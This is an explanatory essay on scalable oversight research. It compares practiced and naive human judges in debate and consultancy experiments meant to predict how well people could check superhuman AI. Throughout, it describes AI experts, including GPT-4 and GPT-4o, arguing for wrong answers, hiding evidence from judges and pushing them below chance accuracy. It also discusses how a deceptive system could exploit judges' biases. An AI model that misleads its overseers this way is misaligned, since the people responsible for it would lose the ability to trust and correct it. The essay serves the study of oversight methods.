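# Practiced or naive judges as stand-ins for the future overseers of superhuman AI

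## Whom are the judges in an oversight experiment meant to stand in for?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker supervisor can accurately check a stronger AI system. The need arises from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind of answer they rated highly. If the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), this training produces a model that sounds truthful but may not be.

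The AI systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet, so researchers test oversight methods on stand-ins. In a typical experiment, a judge, usually a person and sometimes a model, decides which of two answers is right after hearing from someone who knows more. Some studies use practiced judges, who have done many sessions of the same kind of task, usually with feedback. Others use naive judges, who have little or no experience with it. Researchers then use the results to predict how the future overseer will perform, meaning whoever will check the work of AI systems that exceed human ability. Which kind of judge gives the better prediction depends on who that overseer turns out to be and on what "practiced" means.

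### Why a more capable system is hard to check

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. An expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify even one. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and the lawyer could quickly say whether they defeat the client's purpose. Many proposals for scalable oversight similarly have the machine search and leave the human the smaller job of judging what it found.

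A human must still be able to do the smaller job. An overseer would not grasp a superhuman system's reasons for its outputs without help, and the system's explanations could be convincing but wrong. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a system that learned from human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer, as Irving and Askell observed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019).

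On narrow tasks, AI is already more accurate than the ordinary rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared an AI fact-checker with people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the individual raters 75.1%. The researchers had trustworthy labels to score both against, but much of alignment research has none, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval of such work does not show that a result is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of oversight in four games, including debate and the planting of hidden flaws in code, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

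### People in place of machines

Irving and Askell called for experiments with human subjects on this problem. They did not claim the idea was new, since the research organization Ought already had teams of people splitting hard questions into parts and reassembling the answers, in imitation of another oversight method. No language model could hold a serious debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI systems and testing how well other people judged them. Researchers in human-computer interaction call a person who plays the machine a "Wizard of Oz". To score the judge, the experimenter must know the right answer and the judge must not. Such tests therefore use questions with known answers, although debate is meant for questions without them.

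Irving and Askell also gave a reason why the choice of judge might matter a great deal. In their account, debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments that he or she could never have found alone, and so gets closer to the truth, while a weak judge has biases that the debaters can exploit. If so, there may be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it does harm, and debate could pass a test with one group of judges and fail it with another. They called the threshold an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on.

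Most experiments since then follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues first carried out in 2022. Non-experts supervise a system that is better than they are at some task, and experts who are better than the system check how the supervision went. In a clear example from Bridgers's 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, the non-experts are ordinary raters, the system is an AI fact-checking assistant, and the experts are professional fact-checkers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) counts its debate experiments as a variant of sandwiching.

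Debate and consultancy are two ways of filling the middle layer. Irving and Askell used the example of choosing where to go on vacation. In a debate, one expert argues for Alaska and an equally able one argues for Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge, who knew nothing about passport offices, now knows enough to decide. In a consultancy, one expert argues for a single answer, which in most studies is wrong half the time. A consultant arguing for Alaska could mention the passport but not the expedited service, and the judge would have to think of asking about it. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of present-day training, in which a rater working alone faces a single system that may be misleading.

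The experts in these experiments need a real advantage over the judge, which researchers mainly create in two ways. The first is an information gap, made by hiding material from the judge. Michael and colleagues gave their debaters a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. But a judge given the story and an hour to read it would be the debaters' equal. The second is a capability gap, an advantage in skill or reasoning that would remain even if the judge had all the material. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, created one by having weaker language models judge stronger ones. On tasks with no hidden text, they found little or no benefit from debate over asking the judge directly.

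Hiding a text from the judge and using a weak model as the judge are both poor substitutes for the gap between a future overseer and a superhuman AI. Hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, as Shah and colleagues note, whereas a future AI will probably also reason and persuade better than its overseer. A weak model does reason worse, but perhaps so much worse that its verdicts are mostly noise. The first problem is more pressing for human judges, because those who spend hours practicing on hidden stories are practicing against people who know more than they do but are no cleverer.

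### What "practiced" covers

The word "practiced" covers five things that can occur separately: familiarity with the procedure, feedback on past verdicts, selection for talent, familiarity with the particular debaters or models, and knowledge of the subject.

Anyone who judges repeatedly becomes familiar with the procedure, learning, for example, how long to let a debate run or when to press a debater with a question. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

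Feedback is a separate matter, because a person can judge hundreds of answers and never learn which verdicts were right. Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer after each debate, and they scored the judge by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who extends twice and ends at 80% on the right answer scores about −0.42. With 80% on the wrong answer the score is about −2.42. A leaderboard ranked the averages, so an overconfident judge had both the means and a motive to notice. The researchers did this to make the judges as effective as possible, and they say in a footnote that a debate system in real use will not necessarily provide such feedback.

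A judge's talent is easy to mistake for the effect of training. Irving and Askell took their model from Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where some amateurs, the "superforecasters", outperformed their peers and many professionals for years. They hoped that researchers could "find, train, or assemble" superjudges in the same way, but finding talented judges is different from training them or assembling them into a group. Twelve of the 19 participants in the New York study came from a university debate team. Differences in talent can also affect results when nobody recruits for it. Jain and colleagues drew their raters from a pool screened only for general competence, and the raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third waves of the study. The researchers attribute this to practice, which is probably right, but a pool's accuracy can also rise because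 its weaker members stop coming back.

Practiced judges also get to know the debaters. The same 19 people debated and judged one another for months. The platform hid their names until a debate was over, but Michael and colleagues write that judges' decisions depend on their idea of how debaters behave and how skilled they are. Some judges also faced GPT-4, which kept repeating quotations it had already used, and knowing this habit helps mainly when the debater is GPT-4.

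Many experimenters want judges who lack subject knowledge, since a judge who already knows the answer does not need the debate. But Michael and colleagues expect judges to grow more familiar with a topic as they keep judging, and they let each participant judge only one question per story. Irving and Askell insisted that skill in judging is different from expertise, and hoped it would carry over between subjects, which expertise often does not.

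So a judge can have some of these and lack the rest. The New York judges knew the procedure, got feedback, had some selection behind them and had met their opponents many times, and by design they knew nothing of the story. A cardiologist who starts grading medical answers this week knows the subject and perhaps has a talent for the work, and that is all. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each participant judges a single debate. That design keeps one debate from influencing the next, and it also leaves no earlier verdict to learn from. (Some papers call a judge "naive" who answers without help from any expert; such a judge may have a great deal of practice.)

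### Descriptions of the future overseer

Researchers describe the future overseer in different ways. Michael and colleagues want skilled judges who are not experts in the subject. The judges would get continuous feedback and calibration training, which is practice at matching their stated confidence to how often they are right. They would judge debates between AI systems, human experts or both on a wide range of questions. Their verdicts would train an AI judge, which would score the very large number of debates from which AI debaters learn. People would keep correcting the AI judge as the subjects changed and the debaters improved. These human judges would closely resemble the ones Michael and colleagues already had, but they would cover more subjects and hear more skilled debaters.

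In the work of Jain and colleagues, the overseer has an AI assistant and sees only the cases that are hard for the AI. The system rates each sentence up to 50 times and sends it to people when no more than 62% of the usable ratings agree. People received 280 of the 1,918 sentences this way, and their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This division of work raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters could also see the assistant's search results and quotations. In the third wave, with more practiced raters, the search results and quotations made no measurable difference, and a fuller display with the AI's own verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. If the study had stopped after the second wave, its results would have supported giving search results to overseers who no longer gained from them. Jain and colleagues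 conclude that human raters will have to get better as AI does, and they expect some of the human work to shift towards writing the rules that AI raters follow and checking how those raters perform.

Shah and colleagues consider careful human oversight, even with AI help, too expensive to apply to everything a powerful system does, so cheaper AI judges would approximate it and ask for guidance when unsure. Much would then depend on a small number of human verdicts. Shah and colleagues imagine domain experts giving some of these, such as scientists judging a debate between AI systems over the best design for carbon capture. Such experts are the opposite of the layperson in Michael and colleagues' plan, though Shah and colleagues leave the form of human involvement open.

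Irving and Askell could not rule out a need for tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, and a workforce of that size cannot consist of superjudges. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people checking an AI's answers, suggests getting around this by studying the most successful judges and training models to imitate them. In that case, the best few judges in an experiment would be a better guide to the future than the average. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, stresses that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems. The people at each stage need not resemble one another, so there may be no single overseer to predict.

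The future overseers may well come from the same labor market as the laboratories' present raters, so those raters are some guide to who the overseers will be. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes how Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers and places them on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its rival Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* puts Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from at most $10 million a year earlier. Lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates grade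 models' answers in this industry, and *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) adds laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with a full-time job elsewhere. These companies mostly buy knowledge of a subject, the one component of practice that the New York experiment excluded. Part-time work for people between jobs also seems a poor way to build up the other four components, though some contractors surely stay long enough to do so.

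Those who favor practiced judges expect the overseers of superhuman AI to be selected, trained and corrected over a long time, so experiments with people who see the task only once will underrate those overseers. Those who favor naive judges reply that much of what judges learn from practice is about familiar opponents and questions with known answers. They expect even an experienced judge to be closer to a beginner when facing a far stronger system on questions whose answers nobody can check.

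## Why might practiced judges be the better stand-ins?

The case for practiced judges rests partly on a guess that future overseers will be selected and trained for the job. It also rests on two claims about measurement, which could hold even if that guess is somewhat off. First, when a beginner gives a wrong verdict, the experimenter often can't tell whether the oversight method is weak or the beginner misunderstood the task. Second, a method like debate is meant to work when everyone plays well, which takes practice.

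### The steps of the argument

Developers have a practical reason to want skilled judges. They reuse the verdicts, so one person's mistake can affect many later ones, and paying for better people looks cheap by comparison. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for example, Arnesen's team turned a copy of GPT-4 into an AI judge by training it on 1,611 transcripts labeled with human verdicts, roughly 10% of which may have been wrong. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides on work in progress, Bowman plans for a human judge who trains with feedback on questions from a domain where the answers are known. The guess that future overseers will be practiced could be wrong, since the part-time contractors who grade models' answers today mostly don't match that description, but verdicts on the most capable systems seem an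 obvious place to spend money.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that many people misunderstood the scoring when they began training to judge debates between language models. The trainees were shown a quadratic score, which penalizes the squared distance between the probability someone states and the outcome, and so rewards people for stating their true confidence. Many concluded instead that they should be as confident as possible every time. Their scores would have done little to correct them, because the extra penalty for overconfidence can be small. In the usual form of the rule, someone who is right 80% of the time loses 0.16 per question on average by saying 80%, and 0.18 by always saying 95%. Khan and colleagues removed the score, told the judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence and had them complete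 a calibration exercise that took an hour or two. If they had given each person only one debate, they would have recorded a good deal of false confidence and might have attributed it to debate.

The claim about playing well comes from game theory. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models debate as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. It argues, by analogy with complexity theory, that optimal play would let a judge who can only make quick checks settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that most theorists believe is far larger than what such a judge could check alone. The result does not cover debates in which the honest side forgets its best evidence. The hope for real debates, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every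 Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

People who are new to the game are probably a long way from equilibrium. A debater may lie, and a judge may let the lie pass, because neither has yet suffered for it. Michael and colleagues say they told judges the right answer after every session for this reason. They could collect only a limited number of debates and wanted to get as close as practical to the equilibrium between human players. They also let judges decide how to treat a lie, and judges typically turned strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious one. A group that plays together for months can settle on a norm like that, and debaters can learn to expect it.

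This part of the argument has a gap, because the judge is not a player in the original game. The debaters adapt to the judge, so the theory requires only practiced debaters and a judge predictable enough to adapt to. A large pool of beginners might be predictable enough, since its average behavior would barely change from week to week. Michael and colleagues' version requires practiced judges because they also scored the judge, which made the judge a third player who could improve. That is the right model only if future overseers will also keep learning from their mistakes, so the argument again depends on the guess about the overseers' job.

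### The New York experiment

The 19 people in Michael and colleagues' experiment all worked for New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates from the debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation. The judges also debated, so they could learn firsthand what defending a wrong answer involves. The group ran pilots in the fall of 2022 and collected its data between February and August 2023.

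The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues kept the questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. Because the stories were science fiction, general knowledge did little to help a judge who hadn't read them. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

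After the judge gave that estimate, the two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and the debaters took turns. A turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Judges received both debaters' speeches at once, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have been a clue. In consultancy, the single expert could write twice as much.

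The score, log₂(p) − 0.05t, also determined when a judge should stop. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect to score −0.47 before the penalty for length. If another round would make the judge 92% sure, the expected score rises to −0.40, and the gain of 0.07 exceeds the round's 0.05 penalty. A round that would only bring the judge to 91% gains 0.03, which is less than the penalty. The screen displayed what the judge's current probabilities would earn if either answer turned out to be right. Pay was hourly and did not depend on the score, so the incentive to score well had to come from the leaderboard.

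The group completed 413 sessions. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies between people. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the methods were equally good. Some of the questions were flawed, and the researchers estimated that even a judge who knew the story would be right only about 92.5% of the time. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

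The remaining 163 sessions used GPT-4 as the expert, and the two methods were about equally accurate, at 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. Replacing the weak AI players with skilled people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. A study with only weak players would have found no advantage for debate. This is good evidence for measuring a method when its players are at their best, but the comparison varied the debaters' skill rather than the judges'.

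Two sessions on the same question show how the methods differ. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans because he wants scapegoats for his plan. In the debate, the honest side quoted a passage in which the Cubans, now under arrest, complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. The judge asked whether this meant Pashkov and how the framing worked, and finished 99% sure of the right answer. In the consultancy, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer, that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and repeatedly cited one remark he made about favoring disturbances near the United States. The judge asked what evidence a defender of the other answer would use, requested the first and last passages of the story, and eventually suspected that the consultant might be hiding something. After eleven rounds, the judge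 still gave the wrong answer a 60% probability. The judge's questions were sensible and showed familiarity with the task, so a beginner's confusion is unlikely to explain the failure.

Some judges were much better than others. The top half were each right in at least 90% of human debates, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. But picking out the top half after seeing the results overstates how good they are, because nobody judged very many debates and some people will have landed there by luck. The statistical model in the paper's appendix tries to allow for this. Its estimates imply a narrower spread, in which a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time and a judge one standard deviation below about 79%.

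Judges were still overconfident after months of feedback. When judges in human debates put at least 95% on an answer, they were right 88% of the time. A logarithmic score penalizes such mistakes heavily, and a judge who puts 95% on the wrong answer loses 4.3 points. The average score was between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancy and in both kinds of session with GPT-4, which is worse than the −1 a judge would get by answering 50% at the start and ending the session.

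### Which mistakes could training remove?

Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of error in the human debates and consultancies that judges got wrong, about 24 debates and 25 consultancies. A session could have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column is an interpretation and not part of their data.

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies | Could training the judge remove it? |
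|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% | Largely |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | Yes |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% | Largely |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% | Yes |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% | Perhaps |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | In part |
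| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% | No |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent | 21% | 0% | No |
| The question was faulty | 13% | 4% | No |

If every debate that ended too early had continued and the judge had then decided correctly, accuracy would have risen from 84% to just under 90%, most of the way to the estimated ceiling. But these mistakes don't clearly show that practice helps, since the judges who made them already had practice and feedback. They look like the slips of experienced people who are tired or in a hurry. In the *Cool War* debate, for example, the judge complained that one side had not mentioned arms, then admitted a turn later that both had.

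Changing the rules may prevent judges' mistakes better than more training would. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one round after the opening statements or a change of mind before they end a debate. Khan and colleagues later fixed every debate at three rounds, partly to prevent early stopping. Because such rules protect beginners as well as veterans, the mistakes they prevent are not a reason to insist on practiced judges.

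Careful questioning sometimes got evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and the group exchanged techniques for it, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become more difficult with harder questions and with experts who are better at hiding things. It is also unclear whether training can correct false intuitions. Bowman closes his slides by asking whether human judging has important blind spots that training can't remove. Only experiments with trained judges can answer that, because a beginner's permanent blind spot looks the same as a passing misunderstanding. This is perhaps the best reason to use practiced judges, and it applies even if the future overseers are less practiced than the people in the experiment.

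### Did the judges improve?

Although the New York study lasted for months, it does not show how much practice helps judges. The checks in its appendices compare results across stories, questions and judges, but none tracks accuracy over time. The experiment also changed too much for a simple before-and-after comparison. Participants came and went as their availability changed, and the researchers added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July. They began regular feedback sessions, in which the group discussed the debates that had gone wrong, only when people were already quite experienced with human debate.

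This order of events complicates the main result. The 84% for debate comes from the whole period, including people's first weeks. The 74% for consultancy comes only from the last months, when judges had more experience overall but were new to consultancy. General experience would favor consultancy in this comparison, while experience with the particular method would favor debate. Michael and colleagues adjusted for which judges took part in which sessions, and the odds of a right verdict in consultancy were still about half those in debate. However, they didn't adjust for how experienced each judge was at the time. Beginners who see a single session of one kind start with equal experience, but an experimenter using practiced judges has to make sure they have practiced every method equally.

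### Judges who trained first and then got no feedback

Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges more carefully. They recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, looking for fluent English and strong general reasoning, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. The questions were divided equally between debate and consultancy, with and without the chance to question the models. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories and weren't shown the answers.

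The researchers then let nine people go, dropping the quarter who agreed least with the other judges and anyone whose written explanations they rated as low in quality. They chose not to use accuracy, because they wanted a procedure that would still work on hard questions whose answers nobody knows. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

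The 21 who stayed spent five weeks judging while the researchers tried out different models and prompts, and then took the main test of 47 questions each. They received no feedback after the first week of training. Khan and colleagues say they withheld it during the test to reduce learning effects, which would have mixed changes in the judges with differences between the methods. Michael and colleagues saw learning as the way judges would approach equilibrium. Both views are reasonable, and researchers can accommodate both by training judges first and measuring afterwards.

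In the main test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Debate had the same ten-point advantage in New York, but here the judges had trained equally on both methods, so unequal practice is less likely to explain the New York result.

These judges had also judged far more sessions than those in New York. They had each judged about 160 before the main test began, whereas the New York participants each judged about 22 in the whole study and debated in roughly as many more. The New York judges got more feedback, yet Khan and colleagues' judges did at least as well on the same kind of question. In debates, Khan and colleagues' judges tended to be underconfident, while the New York judges were overconfident near the top of the scale. In debates without questions from the judge, 65% of the verdicts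 in Khan and colleagues' study were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. The comparison is rough, because the debaters were different and Khan and colleagues did not let judges state more than 95% confidence. Still, it suggests that a week of being told the right answers and an hour or two of calibration training may provide most of the benefit of feedback on this task, and that continuous feedback adds less than its advocates hope.

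There is also little sign that the judges kept improving. In debates where the judge asked no questions, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across rounds of experiments. The models, prompts and questions changed each time, so the judges could have improved modestly without it showing in their accuracy. But near the end of the study, when the judges had the most practice, the researchers gave them weaker debaters, and accuracy fell below its level in every experiment with GPT-4 models. This suggests that the debaters' skill affects accuracy more than another month of judging does.

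The remaining mistakes also came mostly from the debaters. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly. Inattention played a part in 25%, compared with 38% in New York, and misleading intuition in only 5%, compared with 29%. Each team did its own tagging and may have applied the categories differently, but the results roughly match what supporters of practiced judges predict, which is that once judges know what they are doing, most mistakes come from limits of the method or the debaters.

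Khan and colleagues also found that individual judges differed less in debate than in consultancy, where a dishonest consultant could mislead some people much more easily than others. The choice between practiced and naive judges could therefore change the result for consultancy more than the result for debate. That would change the measured advantage of debate over consultancy, which is the number most readers take away from such studies.

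Pooling several judges' verdicts is another way to deal with mistakes. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judges' answers to a question and gave more weight to confident answers, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had seen a different debate about the question, so the researchers could not tell whether pooling had canceled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

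### Selection or practice?

Both studies fail to separate what the judges learned from the abilities they started with. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions that the New York team hired about half of a competitive university debate team, and the six researchers among the participants presumably understood the game from the start. Khan and colleagues' filter removed some of the least accurate people, even though it wasn't based on accuracy. Neither study had a group of unselected people who received the same training, or a group of selected people who received none, so practice could have contributed a lot or very little to the 84% and the 88%.

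Comparing the practiced judges with beginners in other studies doesn't help much, because the studies differ in more than practice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who judged one debate each went from 41.3% to 57.6%, below the practiced judges' 84%. But they judged claims about science and technology, with no hidden story and no verified quotations, and the design ensured that about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Alicia Parrish and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from debate on QuALITY questions, but they used much shorter debates and let the judge skim the story.

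Supporters of practiced judges can reply that mixing talent and training does no harm. If future overseers will have both, an experiment should test people who have both, and nobody needs to know which one explains the results. This seems right for a small group of expert overseers, but a developer that needs thousands of judges has to know. If the New York results came mostly from talent, the developer will soon run out of suitable people, and feedback won't make up for the shortage. If they came mostly from training, it can hire almost anyone careful and teach them. Jain and colleagues' raters improved even though nobody recruited them as specialists, which lends some support to the training explanation, if practice was indeed the cause.

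## Why might naive judges be the better stand-ins?

One argument for naive judges is that practice may stop mattering once the opponent is strong enough. A chess beginner and a grandmaster both lose to a modern engine, and no one could tell from the score alone which of them had studied the game. If overseeing a system far beyond human ability is similar, every overseer will effectively be a beginner, so beginners are the right people to test.

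Supporters can add three claims. A naive judge leaves a wider gap between judge and expert, and these experiments try to imitate a wide gap. A naive judge has also had no chance to learn the habits of today's models, which later models may not share. Finally, practice presumably helps if it has any effect, so a beginner's accuracy should be a cautious lower estimate of a trained overseer's. This last claim is the weakest, though developers would find it the most useful because it would let them infer a safety margin from a cheap online study.

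### Beginners, gaps and habits

The chess comparison suits consultancy better than debate, because a consultant faces the judge alone, as an engine faces a player. In a debate, the judge is more like someone listening to two engines explain why opposite moves are best. A grandmaster would follow more of that than a beginner would, so practice could still help in debate even if it no longer helps in consultancy. Overseers who have never dealt with a superhuman system may also know how to state a probability honestly and when to ask for another round, so they wouldn't be beginners in every respect.

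The claim about the gap treats a naive judge's confusion as if it were the same as being misled by a skilled system. On a question with two possible answers, confusion makes verdicts more random, which pulls accuracy down towards 50%. A system that argues much better than its judge could push accuracy below 50% by leading the judge to the wrong answer most of the time. Using confused judges therefore lowers accuracy without reproducing that danger. An experimenter who wants a wide gap can choose a subject the judges don't understand and still let them practice judging as much as they like.

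The worry about habits has better support. When GPT-4 played the consultant in New York, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suspect that its badly executed lies gave it away. Dishonest human consultants fooled the same pool of judges 40% of the time. Naive judges haven't spent weeks learning to spot GPT-4's clumsy lies, a skill that would be useless against a better liar. But few people are still entirely naive about chatbots. Someone recruited online in 2026 has probably used them for years and formed ideas about how they bluff.

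### Is a beginner's accuracy a lower bound?

Write a(judge, AI) for the accuracy of a certain kind of judge with a certain kind of AI. A study of beginners today measures a(naive, weak). Developers want to know a(practiced, strong), and the difference between the two numbers has two parts:

a(practiced, strong) − a(naive, weak) = [a(practiced, strong) − a(naive, strong)] − [a(naive, weak) − a(naive, strong)]

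Beginners' accuracy with a present-day model is a lower bound on trained overseers' accuracy with a much stronger one only if practice adds at least as much accuracy as beginners would lose by moving to the stronger model. Suppose beginners are right 70% of the time with the present-day model and would be right 50% of the time with the stronger one. Practice would then have to add at least 20 points with the stronger model. If it adds only five, trained overseers will be right 55% of the time, and the supposedly cautious estimate of 70% will be 15 points too high.

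This problem gets worse if, as the argument assumes, everyone is a beginner against a superhuman system. The first bracket is then close to zero, and any loss from the AI's greater strength breaks the bound. It is hard to believe both that practice is worthless against such a system and that today's beginners give a safe underestimate, unless one also expects stronger AI to be no harder to judge.

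That expectation has some basis for debate. In the New York study, stronger experts raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, although nobody knows how far either trend continues. But the first trend comes from debate itself, so anyone who relies on it has just as much reason to test practiced judges.

A beginner's result may still be a lower estimate of how a practiced judge would do on the same task with the same AI, but that assumes experience helps. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge one debate each and found that the way a side presented its case moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. They found no sign that people who reported experience judging debates were more accurate or less swayed by presentation.

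A cautious estimate also needs experts who try their hardest to mislead. In most studies the experimenters assign each side an answer, and the dishonest side has to defend the one it is given. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues acknowledge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that results from such debates describe the average case. A system that wanted to deceive its overseer could choose the false claims that people were most likely to accept.

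Finally, even if beginners' accuracy were a lower bound on that of trained overseers, their results would not give a lower bound on the advantage of debate over consultancy, which could well be larger for beginners.

### Short arguments about long stories

Two studies that found no benefit from debate seem at first to be evidence about naive judges. The earlier one, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), recruited 194 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The judges answered two-choice questions about texts of about 5,000 words, usually science-fiction stories. Fourteen experienced freelance writers had read the texts and written short arguments, each defending one answer with up to three quotations. The judges had 90 seconds per question and could also look through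 the text.

The judges alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments. Quotations improved their accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. Of the 91 people who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

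The writers had worked separately, so neither side had answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, allowed judges up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges answered correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% of the time without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the figures fell to 64.7% and 66.7%, and debate still made no clear difference.

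These judges were practiced, yet they gained nothing from debate. In the first study, they learned after every answer whether they had been right, and more than half of them completed at least 30 tasks. For the second, Parrish and colleagues chose 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, ran a pilot and kept the 16 most accurate, who then found out after each question how much they had earned on it.

The judges' short look at the story is a more likely explanation than their inexperience. People who can read parts of the story themselves need the experts less, and the judges were already right about three times in four without any arguments, which left them limited room to improve.

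### Judges with opinions of their own

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people on Prolific to find judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. They kept 68, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were skeptical of it. The judges assessed 121 claims about the disease, including that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experts and had reference sources to cite, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

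The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, so debate finished ten points ahead. Most of that lead came from judges with mainstream views, for whom it was 15.2 points, while the 4.7-point lead for skeptics could be chance. The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports a lead of 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

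One part of the data bears on the supposed lower bound. In 76 consultancies, GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer to a judge with mainstream views who had started with the right one. The judge kept the right answer in only 39.5% of them. So a model that is now well behind the best could already push people below coin-toss accuracy, at least in sessions like these. A more persuasive system could presumably mislead them more often.

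Rahman and colleagues' judges were closer to naive than those in New York, but they completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, at about eleven minutes each. After 15 sessions, a judge knows the procedure well and has had time to form a view of how GPT-4o argues.

The study by Carro and colleagues is a better test of beginners because each participant saw only one debate or consultancy. It split 507 people across five conditions, and the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from 92 of the participants. Those 92 answered a question about a scientific or technological development, such as nuclear fusion or mirror-image molecules, then read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each speech was at most 100 words.

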